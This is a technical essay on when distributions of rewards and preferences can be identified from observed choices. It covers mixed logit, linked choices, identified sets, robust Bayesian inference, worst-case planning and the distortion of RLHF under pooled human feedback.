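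A different task could separate the mean from the spread. If the agent collected four independent draws from the goal, the total would have a mean of 4m but a standard deviation of only 2s, so it would be worth 4m − 4.13s to the agent. One draw is worth m − 2.06s, so knowing both values would let the observer solve for m and s. The observer would still have to know how much the agent dislikes risk, because the 2.06 comes from the assumption about the worst 5%.

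Inferred rewards can be checked against measurements of something other than behaviour. Wu and colleagues inferred rewards from 159 sequences of mouse behaviour and compared them with recorded dopamine signals. The correlation between the inferred and measured means was about 0.3.

### A population seen on two pairs of roads

Suppose the city opens the scenic but noisy road and the quiet but dull one, and let x = θ₁ − θ₂ be a commuter's log-odds of taking the scenic road. An observer who follows the same commuters on both pairs of roads can compute each commuter's θ₁ = (y + x)/2 and θ₂ = (y − x)/2. These values settle the distribution.

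The observer may instead have y for one sample of commuters and x for another. Even unlimited samples from the same population are then not enough, as these two populations show:

| Population | Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | y | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, one half | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| First, other half | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Second, one half | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Second, other half | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 |

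In both populations, x and y are each 1 for half the commuters and −1 for the rest. But commuters in the first population disagree about scenery and don't care about quiet, and in the second it's the reverse. Only records that link each commuter's x to the same commuter's y can distinguish the two populations.

The variances show what separate samples do determine:

Var(y) = Var(θ₁) + Var(θ₂) + 2 Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

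Var(x) = Var(θ₁) + Var(θ₂) − 2 Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The difference between Var(y) and Var(x) determines the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂, so the observer learns whether people who like scenery more also tend to like quiet more, which y alone could not show. The sum of Var(y) and Var(x) determines Var(θ₁) + Var(θ₂). To separate these two variances, the observer also needs Var(θ₁) − Var(θ₂), which equals Cov(y, x) and can be estimated only by observing both behaviours in the same agents.

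Suppose y has mean 2 and variance 1, and x has mean 0 and variance 3. Both weights then have mean 1, their covariance is −0.5, and their variances sum to 2. Even if the observer knows that the weights are jointly normal, the variance of θ₂ can be anything from 0.13 to 1.87, so the share of commuters who dislike quiet can be anything from 0.3% to 23%.

### Combining separate samples with a prior

The iterative method of Jiang and colleagues applies to separate samples like these. Take the earlier prior with independent weights, means of 0 and variances of 9 and 1. Updating on y gives mean weights of 1.8 and 0.2, so the mean of x is 1.6 when it should be 0. Updating on x corrects this but pulls the mean of y from 2 down to 1.70. A second round brings it back to 1.96, and further rounds converge on a distribution that fits both samples. For jointly normal weights, the limits are:

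| Prior variances of θ₁ and θ₂ | Means | Covariance | Variance of θ₁ | Variance of θ₂ | Share who dislike quiet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 9 and 1 | 1 and 1 | −0.5 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 12% |
| 1 and 9 | 1 and 1 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 19% |

The three priors disagreed about the mean weights when only y was available. The second sample removed that disagreement, and the prior now affects only what the two samples do not determine. The agreement on the means depends on both samples coming from the same population. If the new roads served a wealthier district, the method could still find a distribution that fitted both samples, but that distribution might describe neither population.

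Jiang and colleagues also recommend the method when an analyst has linked data on many outputs, because estimating a joint distribution in many dimensions is hard. Treating the outputs separately makes the computation easier but discards the links between them. For the commuters, those links are the only evidence about which weight varies more.

### Why enough directions are sufficient

A third pair of roads that differ only in quiet would reveal the distribution of θ₂, and with it both variances. Other properties of the joint distribution could remain unknown. For example, finding all four third-order averages, E[θ₁³], E[θ₁²θ₂], E[θ₁θ₂²] and E[θ₂³], takes four pairs of roads with different mixes of the features. In general, finding all the averages of order n takes n + 1 pairs.

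No finite number of pairs of roads is enough for every population. For example, one population could have equal numbers of commuters at three alternate corners of a regular hexagon in the plane of weights, and another could have them at the other three corners. The two populations have the same distribution when measured at right angles to any of the hexagon's sides, so three pairs of roads could fail to distinguish them. Similar examples exist for any finite list of directions.

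If the roads cover every direction, the ambiguity disappears. When two roads differ by d₁ in scenery and d₂ in quiet, the observer learns the distribution of d₁θ₁ + d₂θ₂, which is called a projection. The Cramér–Wold theorem states that the distributions of all projections determine the joint distribution. The proof uses the characteristic function,

φ(d₁, d₂) = E[exp(i(d₁θ₁ + d₂θ₂))],

where i is the square root of −1. Two different distributions never have the same characteristic function, and each value of φ depends on only one projection. Each direction supplies φ along a line through the origin, and together these lines fill the plane. The observer can use different commuters for every pair of roads, since no step requires linking them.

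If the weights are bounded, the roads don't have to cover every direction. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) uses an argument of this kind for choices between lotteries. Projections in n + 1 different directions determine the averages of order n through a system of linear equations, and all the averages together determine a bounded distribution. Infinitely many directions within a narrow range are therefore enough in principle. In practice, roads with nearly the same mix of features give nearly the same equations, so small errors in the data become large errors in the solution.

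### One choice from each person

Most datasets don't contain anyone's log-odds. With one choice from each commuter, the observer learns a single share for each menu. Economists call models for such data random-coefficient models, and the version with softmax choice the mixed logit.

Some populations remain indistinguishable here even if the features vary in every possible way. If half the commuters have weights θ and the other half −θ, every choice between two roads splits 50–50, however strong the weights are. *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2011) shows that the problem doesn't depend on the softmax formula. In its model, the noise is one of the coefficients, and an agent takes an option if the weighted sum of its features is positive. The choice shares identify only the difference between the density of coefficients at b and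 at −b, so swapping one pair of opposites for another leaves the shares unchanged, just as with a ranking and its reverse.

Knowing the sign of one coefficient makes the distribution unique. For example, if nobody prefers to pay more, at most one of b and −b is possible. But Gautier and Kitamura's result requires features that vary without limit, which rules out most real menus.

A third option can also break the tie. Suppose commuters choose between a scenic road and two identical plain ones, with τ = 1. If everyone is indifferent to scenery, a third of them take the scenic road. If half have a weight of 2 on scenery and half have −2, 43% take it. For a small amount q of scenery, the share is approximately

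1/3 + (2/9) q E[θ₁] + (1/27) q² E[θ₁²],

so its slope reveals the mean weight and its curvature reveals the mean square. This relies on the softmax formula, which counts the two plain roads as separate options even if commuters think of them as one.

According to *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2020), Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari showed in 2012 that the distribution of coefficients can be identified even if no feature varies without limit, provided that the analyst knows the distribution of the noise. Without knowing that distribution, Allen and Rehbeck recover all the moments of the coefficients (the averages of their powers and products) from mean choices. They assume that the noise is independent of the coefficients, that each option has features that affect only its own appeal, and that the analyst fixes a scale. The moments determine the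 whole distribution only for some families, such as the normal.

Identification of this kind can still be of little practical use. Quadrupling the data usually halves an estimator's error. Escanciano (2020) proves in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* that no well-behaved estimator of a quantile, or of the share of people below some threshold, can reach this rate in the mixed logit if the analyst doesn't restrict the shape of the distribution.

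This is because people just on either side of a threshold behave almost identically. To reach the usual rate when estimating the share of commuters who like scenery, the analyst would need a function of the recorded choices that averages 1 for people with positive weights on scenery and 0 for everyone else. But choice probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so the average of any such function does too, and it can't jump from 0 to 1 at a weight of zero. Escanciano notes that assuming a parametric distribution or a few discrete types restores the usual rate, but says these assumptions may be too strong. The paper instead recommends a flexible model with a penalty on erratic estimates, but this also adds information that the choices don't contain.

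### Linking two choices by the same person

Recording two choices from each person can distinguish reward distributions that many more single choices cannot. Suppose each commuter chooses twice between the scenic, quiet road and the plain one. If everyone has y = 0, 25% take the scenic, quiet road both times. If half have y = 2 and half have y = −2, 40% do. In both cases, 50% of the pooled single choices are for the scenic, quiet road.

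Links are also powerful when people choose without noise. In the example where A, B and C split 50–50 on every pair, B's share of first choices could be anything from zero to one half. Ask the same people to choose from {A, B} and from {B, C}. Anyone who picks A and then B must have the ranking A, B, C. Everyone else who prefers B to C also prefers B to A, so

share who put B first = share who prefer B to C − share with the ranking A, B, C.

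The linked choices give 50% for that ranking in the polarised population and 16.7% in the evenly spread one. B's share of first choices is therefore 50% − 50% = 0% in the first population and 50% − 16.7% = 33.3% in the second. The one direction still unidentified is how the other first choices divide between A and C. Linking {A, C} with {B, C} settles that too, because anyone who picks A and then C must have the ranking A, C, B.

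With four options, pooled choices from every menu could not distinguish a population split evenly between the rankings "a, b, c, d" and "b, a, d, c" from one split evenly between "a, b, d, c" and "b, a, c, d". Linking each person's choice from {a, b} with their choice from {c, d} would distinguish them, since half of the first population picks a and c, and nobody in the second does. Lin (2020) points out that choices linked across any number of menus always determine the distribution of preferences. A developer collecting human feedback needs an anonymous code that shows which comparisons came from the same person.

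### Restricting what people can prefer

Assumptions about preferences can sometimes replace links. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that pooled choices between lotteries identify the distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility. Lin's 2026 paper gives a short proof using the Cramér–Wold theorem. If everyone's utility is set to 0 for the worst prize and 1 for the best, the share of people who prefer one lottery to another is the share for whom some weighted sum of the remaining utilities falls below a threshold. By varying the lotteries, the observer can obtain every weighted sum and every threshold, and so learn the distribution of every weighted sum.

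Lin's 2020 paper offers another explanation, that lotteries link a person's preference between a and b to their preference between c and d. With the same four options as prizes, a menu can offer the fair coin flips "a or c", "a or d", "b or c" and "b or d", where the first prize is for heads and the second for tails. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers a to b and c to d chooses "a or c". A single choice thus reveals both preferences, and pooled shares from this one menu distinguish the two populations.

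This depends on the independence axiom, which requires that what a person would get on tails doesn't affect which prize they want on heads. People often violate it in experiments, and Lin examines what happens under weaker assumptions:

| Assumption about everyone's preferences | Do pooled choices identify the distribution? |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | Yes |
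| Weighted utility, three prizes | Yes |
| Weighted utility, four or more prizes | No |
| Betweenness | No |

Disappointment aversion adds one number to expected utility, for how much a person minds getting less than the lottery was worth to them. Weighted utility gives each prize a weight as well as a utility. Betweenness requires only that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. The table assumes that everyone prefers more money to less. Without that assumption, the distribution is not unique under weighted utility even with three prizes, although choices linked across three pairs of lotteries make it unique again.

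The number of parameters doesn't explain this pattern. Lin's 2026 paper notes that another model, in which people guard against the worst of many possible beliefs, allows infinitely many parameters and still gives a unique answer. An analyst therefore has to check each class of preferences separately.

Pooled data also can't confirm that the chosen class is right. Lin's 2020 paper constructs a population in which nobody maximises expected utility, because everyone violates the independence axiom in one direction or another. The violations cancel out, so the pooled choices match those of a population of expected-utility maximisers on every menu. An analyst who assumed expected utility would find a perfect fit and a unique distribution, but would be wrong about every person. Linked choices would expose the mistake, because some people would reverse their choice between two lotteries after both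 had been mixed with the same third lottery.

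## What can be concluded without relying on one prior?

Some conclusions about a population hold under every reward distribution consistent with the observed behaviour, so an analyst can draw them without choosing a prior. If a quantity h(θ) is constant on each fibre, then h(θ) = k(G(θ)) for some function k, and applying k to the observed behaviour gives the distribution of h.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

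Skalse and colleagues extend this idea to anything an analyst might want to compute from a reward. Let f turn a reward into data and let g turn it into the answer the analyst needs. The task tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. Each fibre of f then lies inside a fibre of g. In a population, this makes the distribution of answers identified even when the distribution of rewards is not.

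Suppose an analyst has the softmax policies of many commuters and wants to know what each commuter would do in the same city if they never made mistakes. Rewards that give the same softmax policy also give the same optimal policies, so the analyst can answer this without knowing which of those rewards is correct. For example, all three rewards found earlier for the commuter between home and office make it optimal to go to the office and stay there, even the one under which the commuter hates the trip in.

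Skalse and colleagues find that most of the common kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons between outcomes are an important exception, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. If a passenger prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and on time to late, that order doesn't determine whether they would prefer a bus that is always on time to one that is early half the time and late the other half.

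A new environment often demands more than the old data contain. Take the bus that is on time 90% of the time, and a passenger whose behaviour shows that they expect a reward of 9 from boarding. The operator then cuts staff, and the bus is on time only half the time. All these rewards fit the old behaviour:

| Reward if on time | Reward if late | Expected reward before | Expected reward after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
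| 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| −13.75 | 213.75 | 9 | 100 |
| 36.25 | −236.25 | 9 | −100 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen simultaneously for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, however slightly. For any target values assigned to those states and actions, some reward fits the old data and has those values as its expected rewards in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome. If the passenger's reward depends only on boarding, it is still 9 after the cuts. Potential shaping is still possible even then, and it was enough to change what the commuter at the office would do with one decision left.

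### Computing an identified set

When a quantity is not identified, the analyst can still report its identified set. If there are finitely many possible rewards, linear programming does this exactly. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Let μᵢ be the share of agents with reward i, cᵢ the value of the quantity for such an agent, and Aⱼᵢ the probability that the agent makes choice j. If bⱼ is the observed share of choice j, the program is

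minimise or maximise Σ cᵢμᵢ, subject to Σ Aⱼᵢμᵢ = bⱼ for every j, Σ μᵢ = 1 and μᵢ ≥ 0.

Solving it once in each direction gives the two ends. Mixing the two solutions gives every value in between.

In the example where A, B and C split 50–50 on every pair, the variables are the shares of the six rankings. Writing μ(ABC) for the share who rank A first, B second and C third, the constraints from the data are

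μ(ABC) + μ(ACB) + μ(CAB) = 1/2 (A over B),

μ(ABC) + μ(BAC) + μ(BCA) = 1/2 (B over C),

μ(ABC) + μ(ACB) + μ(BAC) = 1/2 (A over C).

The quantity of interest is B's share of first choices, μ(BAC) + μ(BCA). Its minimum is 0, reached by the polarised population described earlier, and its maximum is 1/2, reached by a population split evenly between "B, A, C" and "C, A, B". The share can't be higher because everyone who puts B first also prefers B to C, and only half the population does. Linear programming duality guarantees that every bound from a linear program has a proof of this kind, in which a weighted sum of the observed shares limits the quantity.

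The programs can become large. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, although comparing every pair supplies only 45 shares.

The calculation is simpler for the scenic, quiet road because the observer knows each agent's y and can treat each fibre separately. The largest possible share of agents with θ₁ > θ₂ is the share whose fibre contains at least one such reward. The smallest is the share whose fibre contains only such rewards. With no limits on the weights, every line θ₁ + θ₂ = y contains rewards of both kinds, so the share can be anything from 0% to 100%.

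Limits on the weights help only if they treat the two features differently. Suppose both weights must be at least −5. The mean of θ₁ then has to lie between −5 and 7, but any agent with y above −10 can still have either weight larger, so the share remains almost unrestricted. A limit on quiet alone is much more informative. If y is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, the identified sets are:

| Limits on θ₂ | Share with θ₁ > θ₂ | Mean of θ₁ |
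| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% to 100% | Any value |
| At most 1 | 50% to 100% | 1 or more |
| Between 0 and 1 | 50% to 98% | 1 to 2 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 84% to 98% | 1.5 to 2 |

In the last row, the 84% of agents with y above 1 must have θ₁ above 0.5, and therefore above θ₂. These limits are assumptions too, but an analyst can argue for or against "nobody's weight on quiet exceeds 0.5" more easily than the shape of a whole prior.

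### Finite data and many priors

So far we have assumed that the distribution of y is known exactly. With a finite sample, the analyst is uncertain both about where the identified set lies and about where the truth lies inside it. More data reduces the first uncertainty but does not resolve the second.

Suppose every commuter's weight on quiet is between 0 and 1. If m is the mean of y, the average weight on scenery lies between m − 1 and m. An analyst can combine a uniform prior for the average weight on quiet with data on m to get a 90% credible interval for the average weight on scenery, meaning an interval with 90% posterior probability. With unlimited data and m equal to 2, the identified set runs from 1 to 2, but the credible interval runs from 1.05 to 1.95. If the true average is 1.02, the credible interval excludes it however many commuters the analyst observes.

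Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples the shortest Bayesian credible sets generally leave out parts of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges. A confidence set has to cover the true value at the stated rate wherever that value lies, including at an edge, so it must leave room for sampling error there. A credible set from one prior can leave out parts of the identified set to which that prior assigns low probability.

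Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, reach the same conclusion without assuming a known likelihood. They add that the prior within the identified set affects only which parts of the interior seem more likely, not where the boundary lies. An analyst can therefore infer the identified set itself. Liao and Simoni's credible sets for it need no prior on the unidentified parameters and have correct frequentist coverage.

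Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, base a method on this division. They split the prior into a part the data can revise, here the prior for the distribution of behaviour, and a part the data can never revise, here the conditional distributions on the fibres. They keep a single prior for the first part but allow, for the second, every conditional distribution that puts all its probability on the fibre. Bayes' rule then gives a class of posteriors instead of one.

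Across the class, the lowest posterior probability of a claim is the probability that the whole identified set satisfies it, and the highest is the probability that at least part of the set does. As with the shares above, a claim is least probable when the conditional distributions give it zero probability wherever they can, which is everywhere except where the whole set satisfies it.

Suppose the analyst has an exact y for each of 100 commuters, with a sample mean of 2 and a known variance of 1, and starts from a flat prior for m. The posterior for m then has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average weight on scenery must exceed 0.9 if m exceeds 1.9, so the probability that it exceeds 0.9 is at least 84%, whatever the conditional distributions. The probability that it exceeds 1.5 can be anything from practically 0% to practically 100%, depending on those distributions. The 50% obtained with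 the uniform prior came entirely from that prior.

Giacomini and Kitagawa also define a robust credible region, which has at least the stated probability under every posterior in the class. In this example:

| Commuters observed | 90% credible interval from the uniform prior | 90% robust credible region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.02 to 1.98 | 0.84 to 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 to 1.95 | 0.98 to 2.02 |
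| Unlimited | 1.05 to 1.95 | 1 to 2 |

They prove that the robust region covers the true identified set at the right rate in large samples if that set is convex and regularity conditions hold. They also suggest reporting how much of the apparent precision comes from the prior, by comparing the width of the interval under a single prior with that of the robust region. With 100 commuters, the interval under the uniform prior is 28% narrower than the robust region.

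Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, apply this approach directly to choice data. They place a flexible prior on the choice probabilities alone, draw possible choice probabilities from the posterior, and compute the identified set for each draw, which gives a posterior for the set. Under their conditions, this posterior concentrates on the true set as the data grow, so the influence of the prior fades. The identified set may be empty for some draws, and the share of such draws measures the evidence against the model. The earlier cycle of three 70% majorities has an empty identified set because its linear program has no solution.

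### Are the bounds too wide to use?

One complaint is that such bounds are often too wide to be useful. If an analyst studies the scenic, quiet road and reports that between 0% and 100% of commuters care more about scenery, the planner learns nothing. Giacomini and Kitagawa's application, the effect of monetary policy on the economy, gives the complaint some support, because every 90% robust region they report contains zero under various combinations of restrictions standard in that field.

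They reply that the width is itself informative, and that a narrow interval would have hidden how little the data and the restrictions established when the restrictions concerned only the signs of effects. In that case, the sharper conclusions of a standard Bayesian analysis came largely from the prior. Stronger restrictions narrowed the estimated sets and could give informative results about the direction of the effect on output. They recommend publishing the robust results alongside the standard ones, so that readers can see what each assumption contributes. In the commuter example, lowering the limit on quiet from 1 to 0.5 halves the identified set for the mean of θ₁.

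Bounds can also be narrow without strong assumptions. If 90% of people prefer B to A, 80% prefer B to C, and people are evenly split between A and C, the linear program bounds B's share of first choices between 70% and 80%. A majority therefore rank B first under every distribution consistent with these figures, although the full distribution of rankings is still unidentified.

The complaint has more force when the analyst knows something about the conditional distributions but not enough to choose one, because admitting every possibility throws that knowledge away. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) argues that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both represent a researcher's knowledge poorly, and proposes sets of priors that lie between them. One way to build such a set is to admit every conditional distribution within some relative entropy of a benchmark.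 Under the earlier prior that makes θ₁ and θ₂ independent with equal variances, half the agents on every fibre have θ₁ > θ₂. With that prior as the benchmark, allowing a relative entropy of 0.02 on each fibre gives a share between 40% and 60%, and allowing 0.1 gives 28% to 72%. The commuters' behaviour doesn't determine the right allowance, but these ranges show how quickly the conclusion weakens as the allowance grows.

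### Choosing when the reward is unknown

A planner who must choose which road to build needs more than a range of possible values. Suppose a commuter has y = θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, both weights are known to lie between 0 and 2, and the city can build only one of three roads. The first is scenic but noisy and is worth θ₁. The second is quiet but dull and is worth θ₂. The third has 60% of each feature and is worth 0.6(θ₁ + θ₂) = 1.2, so it is the only road whose value the data identify. Regret is the value of the best road for the commuter minus the value of the road the planner builds.

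| Road | Value at (2, 0) | Value at (1, 1) | Value at (0, 2) | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenic, noisy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Quiet, dull | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Some of each | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods for applying inferred rewards in a new environment into three groups. One group, best-case methods, takes any reward on the fibre and uses the optimal policy for it. Here such a method could select any of the roads, since each is best for some weights. Lazzati and Metelli call these methods overly optimistic and cite experiments in which the resulting policies failed to reflect what the demonstrator wanted.

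Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret, so they select the road with some of each. Lazzati and Metelli think these methods may be too conservative. They are also generally hard to compute, because finding the worst reward means maximising a convex function, which can have many separate peaks.

Average-case methods minimise average regret under a chosen distribution on the fibre. With the earlier normal priors, variances of 9 for scenery and 1 for quiet give mean weights of 1.8 and 0.2 at y = 2, so the scenic road has the lowest average regret. Swapping the variances makes the quiet road best. With equal variances, both mean weights are 1, and the road with some of each is best.

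### Why the average case needs only the mean reward

In that comparison, the mean weights were enough to find the best road. Lazzati and Metelli's use of average rewards, described earlier, rests on the general version of this fact, which has a short proof. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s of the new environment. The value of the policy under a reward r is

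V^π(r) = Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a),

which is linear in r. Let μ_y be the conditional distribution on the fibre and V\*(r) the value of the best available policy under r. The average regret of π is

∫ (V\*(r) − V^π(r)) dμ_y(r) = ∫ V\*(r) dμ_y(r) − ∫ V^π(r) dμ_y(r).

The first integral on the right doesn't depend on π. By linearity, the second equals V^π(r̄), where r̄ = ∫ r dμ_y(r) is the mean reward on the fibre. If the integrals are finite, minimising average regret therefore means choosing the best policy for r̄. Two priors with the same mean reward on the fibre lead to the same choice, even if they differ in spread or shape.

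This greatly reduces the assumptions a planner has to defend. If the city builds one road for everybody and the planner wants the highest average value, averaging over agents as well leaves only the population's mean weights. The mean of y fixes their sum at 2, so one unidentified number remains. The bounds on the weights may then determine which road is best. If every weight on quiet is between 0 and 0.5, the mean weight on scenery is at least 1.5. This is above the 1.2 needed to favour the scenic road, so that road is best under every consistent distribution. If the upper limit on the quiet weights is 1 instead, the planner can still rule out the quiet road, but the choice between the other two depends on whether the mean weight on scenery exceeds 1.2.

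The argument fails when the planner's objective isn't linear in the reward. Suppose the city can afford both the scenic road and the quiet one, and each commuter takes whichever they value more. If everyone has weights (1, 1), having both roads is worth 1 to the average commuter. If half the commuters have (2, 0) and half have (0, 2), it is worth 2. The mean weights are (1, 1) in both cases, so a planner deciding whether the second road is worth its cost needs to know how tastes vary.

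### Why the worst case needs a limit on rewards

The worst-case rule doesn't require a distribution on the fibre, but it does require a limit on the rewards. Suppose the fibre contains r + kξ for every real number k, where ξ is an unidentified direction. The value of a policy π is then V^π(r) + kV^π(ξ). If some policy has a higher V(ξ) than π, the regret of π grows without limit as k rises, and if some policy has a lower V(ξ), it grows without limit as k falls. Every policy therefore has infinite worst-case regret unless V(ξ) is the same for all policies, in which case ξ doesn't affect the decision.

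Lazzati and Metelli give a similar example for agents that always choose optimally, and note that the worst-case method they discuss therefore restricts every reward to between −1 and 1. They object that nobody knows what bias this particular limit introduces. In the example of the three roads, such a bias can decide which road is built. Suppose that θ₁ can be anywhere from 0 to 10 and θ₂ anywhere from −10 to 10. At y = 2, the largest regret is 2 for the scenic road, 18 for the quiet road and 8.8 for the road with some of each, so a planner who has to commit to one road would now build the scenic one. If the two ranges were swapped, the planner would build the quiet road.

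Worst-case rules can be applied before or after seeing the data, and Lim (2026) compares the two in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*. In Lim's example, a policy's effect in a study population is equally likely to be −2 or 2, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The decision maker also believes that the effect in the target population is zero on average. Approving the policy whatever the study finds therefore has an expected effect of 0 under every permitted prior.

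Suppose the study reports the right sign 90% of the time, and the decision maker takes the worst case separately after each result. After a negative result, the worst permitted prior allows effects of −3 or 3, which gives an expected effect of −2.4. After a positive result, the worst permitted prior allows effects of −1 or 1, which gives 0.8. Since the two results are equally likely, the plan appears to have an expected effect of −0.8. No permitted prior implies this figure, because it combines different priors for different results.

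Lim proves that the inconsistency disappears exactly when the set of priors lets the analyst choose the conditional distribution on each fibre separately. The class used by Giacomini and Kitagawa meets this condition, as does a limit on each commuter's weight on quiet. A belief about an average across several fibres generally doesn't, and Lim argues that an analyst with such a belief shouldn't take the worst case after seeing the data.

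### Worst cases for pooled feedback

Pooled comparisons do not identify the average reward, so a developer who trains one language model for everybody faces a worst-case problem too. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures how badly a training method can do. It assumes that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, where β plays the role of 1/τ, so a higher β means less noise. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio, across populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model it trains, so 1 would be perfect.

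An example with two responses shows how a large ratio arises. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, with β = 10. Suppose 9% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 91% value A at 0 and B at 0.02. The minority almost always choose A, while the majority choose B only 55% of the time because their preference is weak. B therefore wins just over 50% of the pooled comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.09 and B's is about 0.018, so a developer who follows the pooled result picks the response with about one-fifth the average utility.

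Yang proves that the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about β/2, and that Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. Nash learning looks for a model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other model, and it does this without fitting a reward. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation have a distortion of at least about β, even when nothing restricts how far training can move the model from its starting point. With such a restriction, which is common in practice, their distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on how the developer samples the pairs for comparison. The guarantee for Nash learning holds however the pairs are sampled.

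These results compare methods across all populations. A developer who already has the pooled shares can rule some populations out. Suppose everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, and nobody's rewards for A and B differ by more than 10. A linear program over the possible differences then gives the identified set for the average:

| Share choosing A | Average reward difference, A minus B |
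| --- | --- |
| 60% | −1.9 to 4.6 |
| 74% | 0 to 6.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 to 7.3 |

If A's share is above 74%, A has the higher average reward under every distribution consistent with the behaviour. At 74%, the least favourable population for A has about 80% of people preferring A by 2.4 and about 20% preferring B by 10, the maximum difference allowed. If differences of up to 20 are possible, the threshold rises to 83%, and with no limit, no share below 100% is enough.
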